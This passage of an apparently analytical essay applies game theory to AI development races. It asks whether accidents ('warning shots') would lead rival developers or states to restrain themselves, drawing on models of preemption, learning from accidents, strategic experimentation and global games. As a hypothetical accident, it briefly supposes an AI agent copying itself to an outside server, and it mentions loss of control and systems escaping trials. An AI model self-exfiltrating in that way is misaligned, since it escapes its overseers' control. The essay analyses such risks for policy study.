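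If a player in the numerical example puts its own probability at 80% and its rival's at 78%, the premium is 4, and the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 7.5. If an accident then doubles *D* to 400, the premium rises to 8 and the threshold falls to 2.5, so the player deploys sooner because it fears a catastrophe more.

Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified taking part in the race by saying it would be dangerous to leave it to others. Those statements are weak evidence of what drives the firms, because the firms would have commercial reasons to race anyway. The result also holds only if the accident leaves the perceived difference in safety roughly unchanged. An accident at a rival could widen the difference and make the player race even faster, while an accident with the player's own system could reverse it, so that the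 premium becomes a reason to let the rival go first.

### Whether one player's restraint lowers the risk

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh because their analyses differ on whether restraint by one player lowers the total risk. In Tan's comparison, somebody always deploys AGI, so waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe if both players have equal safety standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down holds the frontier back until its rival catches up. Above the upper cutoff, that temporary reduction in risk is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

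Changing one number in the two-developer example has the same effect as Tan's assumption. Suppose that in the dangerous state the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 whenever the rival races, whether or not the developer races too. Against a racing rival, restraint then earns 2 − 16*p* and racing earns 4 − 16*p*. Racing is better by 2 at every value of *p*, so joint racing is always an equilibrium, even if the developers are certain that the world is dangerous. Joint restraint also becomes an equilibrium once *p* reaches 1/3 if a lone racer still creates a risk of 0.3, or 1/4 if the risk is 0.4.

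Tan's payoffs lead to a similar result if we add an outcome in which neither player ever deploys and give it a payoff of zero. With *V* at 30 and *D* at 200, a player whose rival will never deploy gets zero by waiting and loses 26 by deploying, so it waits. A player whose rival is about to deploy loses 40 by waiting and 26 by deploying first, so it deploys. This is a coordination game, as is every case in the suicide region. When a larger expected catastrophe widens that region, it also widens the range in which joint restraint would be an equilibrium.

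Tan rules out restraint by assuming by default that the rival will accelerate once a race is under way. Two of the paper's comparisons show how much the conclusion depends on this assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, and the threshold for striking first rises as war becomes more damaging. In an AI race, a leader that could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy AGI for a long time would again take the risk of catastrophe into account. Tan expects the leader's restraint to break down near the end of the race, when a player that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

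When there are several developers, restraint by one may lower the risk, but only by a limited amount. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main calibration, the transition takes 18 months if the labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

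Each lab generates a third of the cumulative hazard, so even if one lab removed its entire share while the others raced on, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 60%. Gan finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The calculation is only an illustration of how little one lab might achieve, because the 75% and the 18 months come from a published scenario and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at an assumed speed.

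How much one firm's restraint reduces the risk also depends on the likely source of a catastrophe. Restraint removes some of the risk if every additional powerful system creates its own danger, but it may only delay the danger if that comes mainly from the first superintelligence anyone builds and several firms are close to building one. In the main model of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, only the winner's system can cause doom, so joint racing remains an equilibrium at any probability of doom short of certainty. The post's author noted in a comment that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, joint pausing would become the only equilibrium at high enough probabilities.

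### Rival states and the first-mover advantage

Abraham and colleagues also assume that a second racer adds no risk. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, below 1/2. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss *c*, which is no larger if both do.

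A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace raises its chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, *c* must exceed 16. If a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 400, that means a perceived chance of catastrophe above 4%.

Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large *c* is, because if only one country stops accelerating, it still bears the whole shared cost and expects to give up 16. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

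In their version with many rounds, AI also earns returns before AGI arrives. Suppose each country commits to one pace, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If accelerating alone earns a country 2 more per round than the baseline pace, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if the shared cost exceeds 34, instead of 16. Profits from today's AI can therefore raise the level of fear needed for restraint, even if the prize for reaching AGI stays the same.

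*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of this race to include existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could also create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a race makes both great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely. The paper concludes that the United States faces a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. An AI accident would be evidence about loss of control, but might reveal little about the danger of war.

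### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a state would adopt a moratorium on superintelligence for its own benefit. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a less capable laggard, each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. The winner's choice therefore sets the risk for both states. The harm from losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely.

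A state pauses if that cost exceeds a threshold, which is higher when its rival races than when its rival pauses. Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing safely is as good as winning. They fall as technological uncertainty grows. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, and the uncertainty affects how reliably capability and speed determine the winner. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

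| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost at which a joint pause becomes possible | Cost above which racing is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If losing control would be harmful enough, a state will not race here, because its pause slightly lowers the total risk even if the other state races. With the values in the first row, the chance of losing control is 15% if both states race, about 12% if only one does, and zero if both pause.

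When one state is far more capable than the other, an outcome can arise that two equal states do not face. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the other values are as in the first row. If losing control is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". An accident could cause it by worrying both states enough that the frontrunner pauses but the laggard does not. Above about 3.7 times, both pause.

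Pausing may be more attractive in the model than a real moratorium would be. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and Roussel and colleagues assume that its superintelligence would then be perfectly safe. A state would gain less from pausing if some danger remained afterward, or if the moratorium meant giving up superintelligence for good.

Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost of losing control is rising, based on expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. None of this evidence shows how any government weighs that cost against the value of winning, the comparison that decides whether it would pause. The researchers think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

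## What happens while competitors race and wait for evidence?

The thresholds compare beliefs just before an accident with beliefs just after it. But competitors may race for years before anything goes wrong, and years without an accident are evidence too, so we need a model in which time passes.

Suppose that while the two developers race, events arrive at random, at constant hazard rates. In the dangerous state, small accidents arrive at rate *a* per year and catastrophes at rate *c*. In the benign state, small accidents arrive at rate *b* and catastrophes never happen. Over a short time *dt*, the chance that nothing happens is 1 − (*a* + *c*)*dt* in the dangerous state and 1 − *b* *dt* in the benign one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the two, so over *t* quiet years the odds shrink by a factor of exp(−(*a* + *c* − *b*)*t*). In terms of the probability *p*, the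 rule is:

While nothing happens: *dp*/*dt* = −(*a* + *c* − *b*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When a small accident occurs: *p* jumps to *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

The jump is calculated as before, with a likelihood ratio of *a*/*b*. The gradual fall is new, and it happens because each day without an event is slight evidence that the technology is benign, as long as dangerous technology produces more events than benign technology does.

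### Quiet years

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.1 per year, and the developers initially give the dangerous state a probability of 10%. An accident then multiplies the odds of danger by 5, and each quiet year multiplies them by about 0.61.

| Quiet years before the accident | Belief just before it | Belief just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 17% |
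| 5 | 0.9% | 4.4% |

An immediate accident raises the developers' belief above 1/3, the level at which joint restraint became possible in the earlier example. If the same accident happens after two quiet years, their belief is only 17% afterward, and they keep racing. A single accident can raise it above 1/3 only if it happens within the first two and a half months. After two quiet years, an accident would need a likelihood ratio of about 12 to do so, compared with 4.5 at the start.

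The developers are right to feel safer after two quiet years, which would happen 82% of the time in the benign state and only 30% of the time in the dangerous one. But if the world is dangerous, good luck early on makes them harder to persuade of that later.

The calculation probably overstates how reassuring a period without reported accidents should be, because it assumes the technology stays the same, while developers replace their systems every few months. Such a period is also less reassuring if developers can hide their accidents.

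### The price of waiting for an accident

In the dangerous state, if competitors race until something goes wrong, the probability that the first event is a catastrophe is *c* / (*a* + *c*), which is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. A developer that plans to continue until then is assuming that a smaller accident will come first.

Slower development may not improve these odds. If developing at half speed halves both the rate of small accidents, *a*, and the rate of catastrophes, *c*, the first event takes twice as long to arrive on average but is still a catastrophe one time in six. The extra time helps only if people use it, for example to do safety research. The odds improve if developers cut the rate of catastrophes by a larger proportion than the rate of small accidents.

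Christiano worries about societies that are good at stopping small failures, and being good at this can make the odds worse. If better engineering prevents four-fifths of small accidents in both states but no catastrophes, *a* falls to 0.1 and *b* to 0.02. An accident is still 5 times as likely in the dangerous state, so it is just as informative, but the first event is now a catastrophe half the time.

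One accident may also not be enough. With the original rates and a prior of 10%, two accidents raise the developers' belief in the dangerous state above 1/3 if both happen within about 3.4 years, as do three within about 6.6 years. If the state is dangerous, the chance that a catastrophe comes before belief passes 1/3 is about 37% over all possible timings of accidents. This is more than twice the one-in-six chance that the first event is a catastrophe. These figures assume that accidents are independent within each state. If accidents share a cause, the developers would need even more of them.

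### How expecting a warning can encourage racing

Someone who expects a warning before a catastrophe has a reason to race now and stop later. To see how strong this reason is without rivalry, suppose the two developers decide together. Racing earns them 1 more per year than restraint, a catastrophe reduces their payoff by 40, and they discount the future at 10% per year. With the original event rates, racing in the dangerous state loses them an average of 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 per year.

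| Plan | Value if benign | Value if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race whatever happens | 10 | −15 |
| Race until the first accident, then stop for good | 5 | −4.3 |

Each value is the yearly gain or loss divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rates of the events that would end the race. For example, −3 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ −4.3.

Racing no matter what happens is better than holding back only if the probability of danger is below 40%, but racing until the first accident is better up to about 54%. Developers who put that probability at 50% would hold back if they expected no warning, and then no catastrophe could happen. Because they expect a warning, they race and accept a one in twelve chance that the first event is a catastrophe.

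Warnings can only help when developers are less worried. At 30%, they would race with or without the prospect of an accident, so an early accident that stopped them would lower the risk.

The plan depends on the developers stopping after an accident. The value of racing at 50% falls quickly as the chance that they will ignore the accident and race on rises, and it beats holding back only if they are at least 87.5% sure that they will stop. After an accident, four steps remain in the earlier chain to joint restraint. If each had an 80% chance, the race would stop only about 41% of the time. Developers who wrongly count on a warning to stop them would be taking a risk that they would reject if they knew how likely they were to keep racing.

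### Letting others produce the evidence

So far the two developers have made decisions jointly. When they decide separately, each might prefer that the other run the risk that produces the evidence. Economists call this strategic experimentation. In these games, several players repeatedly choose between a safe option, whose consequences they know, and a risky one, which they can learn about only by using it. Each player also sees what happens to the others.

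Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, pointed out that information is a public good in such a game, so players are tempted to let others do the experimenting. But they also found that a player experiments more now if it expects others to experiment later, because its own experiments make their results arrive sooner.

Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015) studies the case closest to warning shots, in which the news is bad. Its example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the nickel–cadmium batteries that aircraft makers had used. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, its rival Airbus responded by going back to nickel–cadmium for the A350.

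In their model, the players' risky machines are either all good or all bad, and bad machines break down more often than good ones. Belief that the machines are bad falls gradually between breakdowns and jumps when one occurs, as in the equations above with the catastrophe removed. The more players use the risky machine, the faster everyone learns.

Suppose a risky machine is either good and never breaks down, or bad and breaks down every two years on average. Each breakdown costs 4, a safe machine costs 1 per year, and the discount rate is 10%. Keller and Rady's formulas give these cutoffs for the probability that the risky machine is bad.

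| Who decides | Uses only the risky machine below | Uses only the safe machine above |
|---|---|---|
| A player who considers only current costs | 50% | 50% |
| One player who can switch after a breakdown | 86% | 86% |
| Two players deciding separately | 65% | 88% |
| Two players deciding together | 92% | 92% |

The option of switching after a breakdown raises the cutoff from 50% to 86%. The same effect led the two developers to race until the first accident. It is larger here because a breakdown is expensive but never fatal.

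Between 65% and 92%, each player is tempted to leave the experiment to the other. If they decided together, both would use the risky machine at full capacity throughout that range. Deciding separately, they use it only part of the time up to 88%, and not at all above that. But between 86% and 88%, they still take a risk that a lone player would refuse, because each expects to benefit from what the other will do if no breakdown occurs.

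Keller and Rady also find that when both players partly hold back, they would turn down a free signal that moved their beliefs only slightly. The signal would help each player choose better, but it would also change the other player's behaviour, and on average the loss from that change would outweigh the gain. A report of a minor AI incident could likewise leave competitors worse off on average if they were learning from one another in this way.

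If a good machine can also break down, one breakdown doesn't prove that the machine is bad, and players may still be optimistic enough to continue. This applies to the AI example, where benign technology has accidents at rate *b*.

### What a prize changes

In this game, a breakdown harms only the player whose machine failed, so a player that stays with the safe machine avoids the harm and still learns from the others. An AI race differs because everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe, and a competitor that holds back falls behind.

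In the earlier two-developer example, with the probability of danger at 10%, a developer whose rival is racing expects a payoff of 2.4 if it races too and 0.8 if it holds back. Letting the rival produce the evidence alone would lower its expected payoff by 1.6, and it would still bear most of the risk. Waiting would give it no extra information, because it would see the rival's accident either way. A prize can therefore remove the temptation to let others experiment. The competitors then produce more evidence than they would if they were only learning from one another, and they also run more risk.

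Cooperation can also have opposite effects in the two settings. Keller and Rady's players would experiment more if they decided together, because each player deciding alone ignores the value of its evidence to the other. AI developers deciding together would also consider the harm that each one's racing might do to the other. They would race less if that harm were larger than the value of the evidence.

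Private gains can encourage experimentation even without a race. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators who share their discoveries and are not competing to be first. They divide their resources between exploration, which creates knowledge that everyone can use, and exploitation, which brings private benefits. Shared knowledge speeds up discovery, the prospect of better innovations encourages still more exploration, and free-riding on others' exploration can fall substantially.

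### Should a society adopt slowly while it learns?

A government that could set the pace for everyone would still have to decide whether to wait for evidence or seek it. Economists disagree about which is better, largely because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and to speed up only once a disaster has become unlikely.

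In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology at that point cannot stop using it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

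In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly when the possible damage is large. They assume that damage grows with the technology's quality, because misuse of a more capable system does more harm. Faster growth also makes future output so valuable that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

In their model, belief in a disaster falls by the same kind of equation as in the two-developer example, but with a rate of 0.05 per year instead of 0.5. Without a disaster, it falls only from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

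The model contains no small accidents and no race. Society learns only from whether the disaster has happened yet, and it survives the disaster, so sectors that have not switched to the technology can still benefit from the lesson. Society learns at the same speed however much it uses the technology, so waiting reduces output somewhat but does not slow learning. If evidence came only from use, a society that waited would learn nothing.

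In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to this assumption. He contrasts "lab learning", which happens without adoption, with learning by doing, in which the harm shows up only when people use AI. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider adoption in the first period makes the planner more likely to discover the harm before the second.

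Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The planner thinks there is a 35% chance of harm and gives the second period nine-tenths of the weight of the first. A planner that could learn nothing would not adopt, since the first period loses 0.4 on average. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can stop if it is and gain another 1 in the second period if it isn't. Given the 65% chance that AI is safe, that second-period gain is worth 0.585 today, which leaves an expected net gain of 0.185 from adopting.

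This argument for speed depends on being able to reverse adoption. If adoption is permanent, Gans finds that a planner inclined to adopt should slow down, while one inclined not to may still adopt a little to learn. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, there is no reason to adopt just to learn.

Gans's reasoning is more convincing for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, than for a catastrophe, because people can see those harms begin and then respond. He notes that worries about catastrophe mostly concern AGI. If only a catastrophe could reveal the danger, racing would produce no evidence that anyone could use, so learning would be no reason to race. If small accidents came first five times out of six, learning would be some reason to race, but it would have to be weighed against the one-in-six chance that the catastrophe came first.

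The two positions are closer than they look, because Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn. That could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, though it might also increase the danger. A small trial is a good idea if it can produce small accidents without much chance of a catastrophe. That may be possible for a medical AI system, which a few hospitals can test, but it is harder for a system that might escape from the trial. In both models, though, a single planner decides, whereas a developer in a race can't run a cautious trial unless its rivals wait for the results.

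### Waiting for safety knowledge

Competitors may also wait so they can learn how to make a technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models great powers that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. The powers share these risks, which include a crisis that escalates by accident and a technology that spreads out of control.

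Whether a state that is behind will wait depends on how hostile the competitors are and how far behind it is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are highly hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it is willing to cut corners for a chance at an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the lagging state catches up, because that state no longer needs to gamble. After a warning shot, a hostile state close behind might therefore race while the leader pauses, as in the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

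Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages someone to use them, so the total risk falls by less than expected or even rises. A repair that engineers learn from an accident could have the same effect. The earlier calculation of a repair's effect held the developers' behaviour fixed. If the repair persuaded them to deploy a system they had been holding back, the risk could end up higher than before.

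### Models that leave out part of the problem

None of the AI race models considered so far combines survivable accidents, learning about the danger and rivalry for a prize. Keller and Rady's players learn from survivable breakdowns, but they face no catastrophe and do not compete for a prize. The society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and the planner in Gans's both learn, but neither has rivals. Fudenberg and Koh include rivalry and a shared disaster, but no learning about the danger. Their review of earlier work on AI races does not describe a model with all three features either. It includes a study by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) on uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about rivals' capabilities, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

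The difficulty of the mathematics may be part of the reason. Horner and Skrzypacz note in a survey that economists have solved games of strategic experimentation only for a limited class of cases, all with two possible states of the world. Adding a prize and a catastrophe would make each player's best choice depend on its position in the race as well as its beliefs.

The claim that expecting a warning encourages racing has firm support only where players can stop when they choose and survive the accidents they learn from. Rivalry could strengthen the effect if each developer expects everyone to stop after the first accident and wants to be ahead when they do. Rivalry could also weaken it, because a developer that expects its rivals to ignore the accident cannot count on a warning to end the race, and so has less reason to think that racing until then is safe.

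## Why does it matter that all competitors see the same accident?

In the two-developer example, when both developers put the probability of danger, *p*, between 1/3 and 1/2, each does best by matching its rival. So even a developer that is sure of its own estimate of *p* must guess what the other will do. Holding back is better than racing by 12*p* − 4 if the rival holds back, and by 4*p* − 2 if the rival races, which is negative when *p* is below 1/2. If the developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back when *q* × (12*p* − 4) + (1 − *q*) × (4*p* − 2) is above zero.

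| Probability of danger | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 34% | 89% |
| 36% | 64% |
| 37.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 45% | 12.5% |

An accident can therefore lead developers to hold back either by making them more afraid or by making each more confident that the other will hold back too. How it affects their confidence depends on what each knows about what the other knows.

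### From private to common knowledge

Suppose an AI agent at one firm copies itself to an outside server. The firm's engineers find out, and a rival hears about it from a former employee. Both firms now have private knowledge of the accident, but neither knows that the other knows. If the first firm emails the rival about it, the rival will learn that the firm knows, but the firm can't be sure that anyone read the email. The accident is common knowledge only if both firms know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end.

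This distinction can change what the firms do. *Global Games*, a survey of the theory by Morris and Shin (2000), illustrates it with the "electronic mail game" that Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. A version of the game applies to two developers. An accident at one firm raises its estimate of danger to 36%, so it will hold back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will too. Its computer automatically emails the rival, the rival's computer confirms receipt, the first computer acknowledges the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing, as 1% of them do.

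A rival that never receives the first firm's email keeps its old, low estimate of the risk and races. If the first firm gets no reply, either its email or the reply was lost, and the email is very slightly more likely to be the one lost. The firm can then be at most 49.7% confident that the rival will hold back, so it races. A rival that received the email but got no acknowledgement of its reply also races, because it thinks the first firm is probably still waiting for that reply and will race. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both firms race even after a hundred confirmations.

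If the accident had raised their estimates to 40%, each firm would need only 33% confidence, and both could hold back in equilibrium as soon as they knew of the accident. Gaps in common knowledge therefore do the most harm when the fear of catastrophe is barely strong enough to make joint restraint possible.

Real executives would probably stop worrying after three or four confirmations. They would have more reason to worry about a rumour, or a confidential report that the rival may not have read. An accident that cuts off electricity across a continent creates common knowledge almost at once, because everyone can see that everyone else has noticed. An official channel between governments could help create common knowledge of accidents that happen out of sight, especially if officials met to discuss each report.

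### How small private errors settle the outcome

Even a very public accident may leave competitors with slightly different estimates of the danger. A coordination game in which each player sees the state of the world with a small private error is called a global game. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* and found that such errors can leave only one equilibrium where there had been two.

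To apply it to the two developers, suppose that each judges its payoffs by its own estimate of *p* and has no other evidence. Suppose also that the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A developer whose estimate is below 1/3 races whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is exactly 1/3 would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. But it thinks the rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it sees at least an even chance that the rival will race, and it races too.

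The same reasoning applies to every estimate up to about 34.6%. But once both developers can work out that a developer with an estimate below 34.6% will race, one at 35% has less reason to trust its rival, and racing becomes the only sensible choice up to 35.3%. The next round of reasoning raises the limit to 35.9%, and so on.

A similar chain of reasoning works down from the other end. A developer above 50% holds back whatever its rival does. A developer slightly below 50% therefore sees a good chance that its rival will hold back, and it needs only a small chance of that to hold back too. The first round of this reasoning lowers the threshold for holding back to 47.7%, and the second lowers it to 45.9%.

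The two chains meet where a developer is indifferent between its strategies while giving its rival an even chance of choosing either one. The advantage of restraint is then:

½ × (12*p* − 4) + ½ × (4*p* − 2) = 8*p* − 3

This is zero at *p* = 3/8, or 37.5%. Below that, both developers race, and above it both hold back. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is better for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in two-player games with two strategies, play settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

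Developers who began at 10% would need an accident with a likelihood ratio of 5.4 to pass 3/8. Accidents with ratios between 4.5 and 5.4 make joint restraint possible but don't bring it about. After an accident with a ratio of 5, both developers race and expect to lose about 1.7 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back.

The threshold of 3/8 equals the sum of the two gains from racing (4 and 2) divided by the sum of the two expected losses that racing adds in the dangerous state (12 and 4). Like the earlier thresholds, it falls if racing becomes less profitable, so a penalty for racing would lead the developers to hold back at a lower level of fear. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, by Morris and Shin, uses the same method to study speculators who profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell it too. When all of them know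 exactly how strong the economy is, attacking and not attacking can both be equilibria, so the model can't predict what a tax on trading would do. When each speculator's information about the economy contains a small private error, there is only one equilibrium, and it shifts with the cost of trading.

Morris and Shin argue in their survey that executives don't need to reason through an endless chain of steps. Someone who has no idea what the other side will do can treat its choice as a coin toss, and this simple rule leads to the same decision. The assumption that only the errors matter is more questionable, because competitors also share evidence, which can undo the result.

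### Why public news carries extra weight

A public signal, such as a published investigation of an accident, is evidence that every developer sees and knows the others have seen. It helps each developer judge the danger, and it helps them predict the others' estimates of it much better than private evidence does.

Suppose a public report estimates *p* with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and each developer also has a private estimate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. A developer that weights the two by accuracy gives about 26% of the weight to the report and 74% to its own estimate. If the report puts the danger at 35%, developers hold back only when their combined estimates exceed 40.4%. If it puts the danger at 40%, they hold back above 35.9%. A developer with the same combined estimate, 38%, after either report would therefore race after the first and hold back after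 the second.

An accident with a likelihood ratio of only 1.24 would move the public estimate from 35% to 40%. Considered only as evidence, that change should make up for a private estimate about 1.8 points lower. In equilibrium, it makes up for one about 8 points lower (34.5% instead of 42.4%). Morris and Shin call the ratio of these two effects the "publicity multiplier", and here it is about 4.4. A conspicuous accident can therefore change behaviour much more than its likelihood ratio would justify, even if no one makes a mistake.

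Advertising provides some evidence of this effect. Advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, and each viewer knows that millions of others have seen the same advertisement. Research by Michael Chwe, described by Morris and Shin, found that the advertisers willing to pay a premium for large audiences tend to sell things people want more if others buy them too, such as beer or Apple's Macintosh, rather than things like batteries. This test is indirect, since Chwe had to judge for himself which products people buy partly because others do.

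Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider players who want their actions to fit both the facts and what others do. If the two aims matter equally and a public and a private signal are equally accurate, each player gives the public signal two-thirds of the weight, although its accuracy alone would justify only half. More public information always helps players who have no useful private information, but it can harm those who do, because an error in the public signal misleads all of them. If a notorious accident turned out to have an innocent cause, developers who had relied on it too much would all have slowed down for nothing. A famous success by one firm's safeguards could be more harmful, since it might reassure every firm at once.

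### When several equilibria return

If public evidence is accurate enough compared with private evidence, the coordination problem comes back. Morris and Shin's survey gives the exact condition for an investment game in which each of two players earns θ by investing if the other invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out earns zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public error, and define:

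γ = (σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²)

If γ is at most 2π, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal. If γ is larger, some values of the signal allow several equilibria. Because τ appears to the fourth power, making the public evidence more accurate has a much greater effect than making the private evidence less accurate by the same proportion.

For the two developers, whose payoffs are different, the same calculation puts the limit on γ at about 196.

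| Typical error of the public estimate | Largest typical private error that leaves one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.4 points |
| 4 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 points | 0.8 points |

If the public error halves from 4 points to 2, the private estimates must become almost four times as accurate to keep a single equilibrium. If they don't, and the public estimate is well inside the range from 1/3 to 1/2, racing and restraint are both equilibria again.

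A thorough public investigation can thus make the outcome harder to predict. When everyone has watched the accident and accepts the official report, developers can choose restraint at 36%, where small private errors alone would have left them racing, but they can also keep racing at 45%. If the heads of the leading firms say on the day of the accident that their rivals will never slow down, each firm may reasonably expect the others to race, and that expectation will prove correct. What people say about one another's plans in the first days after such an accident may matter as much as the evidence about its cause.

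### When a government steps in

After an accident that led competitors to pause, a government might try to settle expectations itself, for example by imposing emergency fines on anyone who resumed development. But Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, found that the decision to intervene also reveals something about the government's position, which can bring back multiple equilibria.

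In their model, a policy maker defends a status quo, such as a fixed exchange rate, against many small players. The status quo collapses if the share of players who attack it exceeds its strength. Players have slightly different private estimates of that strength, and the policy maker can pay to make attacks more costly. In the AI case, the status quo would be the pause, and a competitor would attack it by deciding to race again.

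Suppose a player loses 0.5 by attacking and gains 1 if the attack succeeds, and the policy maker cannot intervene. In the only equilibrium, the pause collapses if its strength is below 0.5. Now suppose the policy maker can impose a fine but loses 0.2 by doing so, measured in the same units as strength. In one equilibrium, players treat the fine as a reason to back down, and the pause survives whenever its strength is above 0.2. In another, players ignore the fine, so the policy maker has no reason to impose it, and the pause still collapses below 0.5.

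Players can read the intervention in different ways because it indicates that the policy maker is neither very weak nor very strong. A very weak policy maker would not find the status quo worth defending, and a very strong one would not need to act. Angeletos and colleagues call the result a "policy trap", because the policy maker's best choice depends on how players expect to respond. The trap remains even if each player observes the policy with a small private error. An emergency rule after an AI accident might therefore sustain a pause, or it might convince competitors that the pause was about to fail.

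### After an accident that changed nothing

Competitors also learn from how earlier attempts at restraint turned out. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models players who can attack a status quo repeatedly. In an AI race, the status quo would be the race, and an attack would be a push for restraint, in which those who slow down give something up and gain only if enough others join them.

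Some players always attack in the first period, because their private estimates suggest that the status quo is very weak. If the status quo survives, everyone knows that it is stronger than some minimum. They all become more pessimistic about a second attack, and each knows that the others have too. If no new information arrives, nobody ever attacks again. The larger the failed attack, the more it discourages the next one, since a status quo that has survived a large attack must be strong.

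New private information can make players willing to attack again. If they initially thought the status quo fairly strong, another attack eventually becomes possible as they learn more, though it may never happen. The model therefore has quiet phases, when no attack can occur, and tense phases, when one might. In the model, the strength of the status quo may predict whether it will eventually fall, but not when or after how many attempts. Public news in each period, such as further accidents, can end a quiet phase and guarantees several equilibria.

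In this model, players are discouraged only by a failed attempt to slow down. If an accident happens and nobody tries to slow down, players learn nothing about how many would have been enough, though they may still learn about one another. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that holds back after a serious accident 70% of the time, and a 40% chance that it never holds back. The developer then sees a 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, chance that the rival will hold back, so it would hold back itself if it put the danger above 38.6%.

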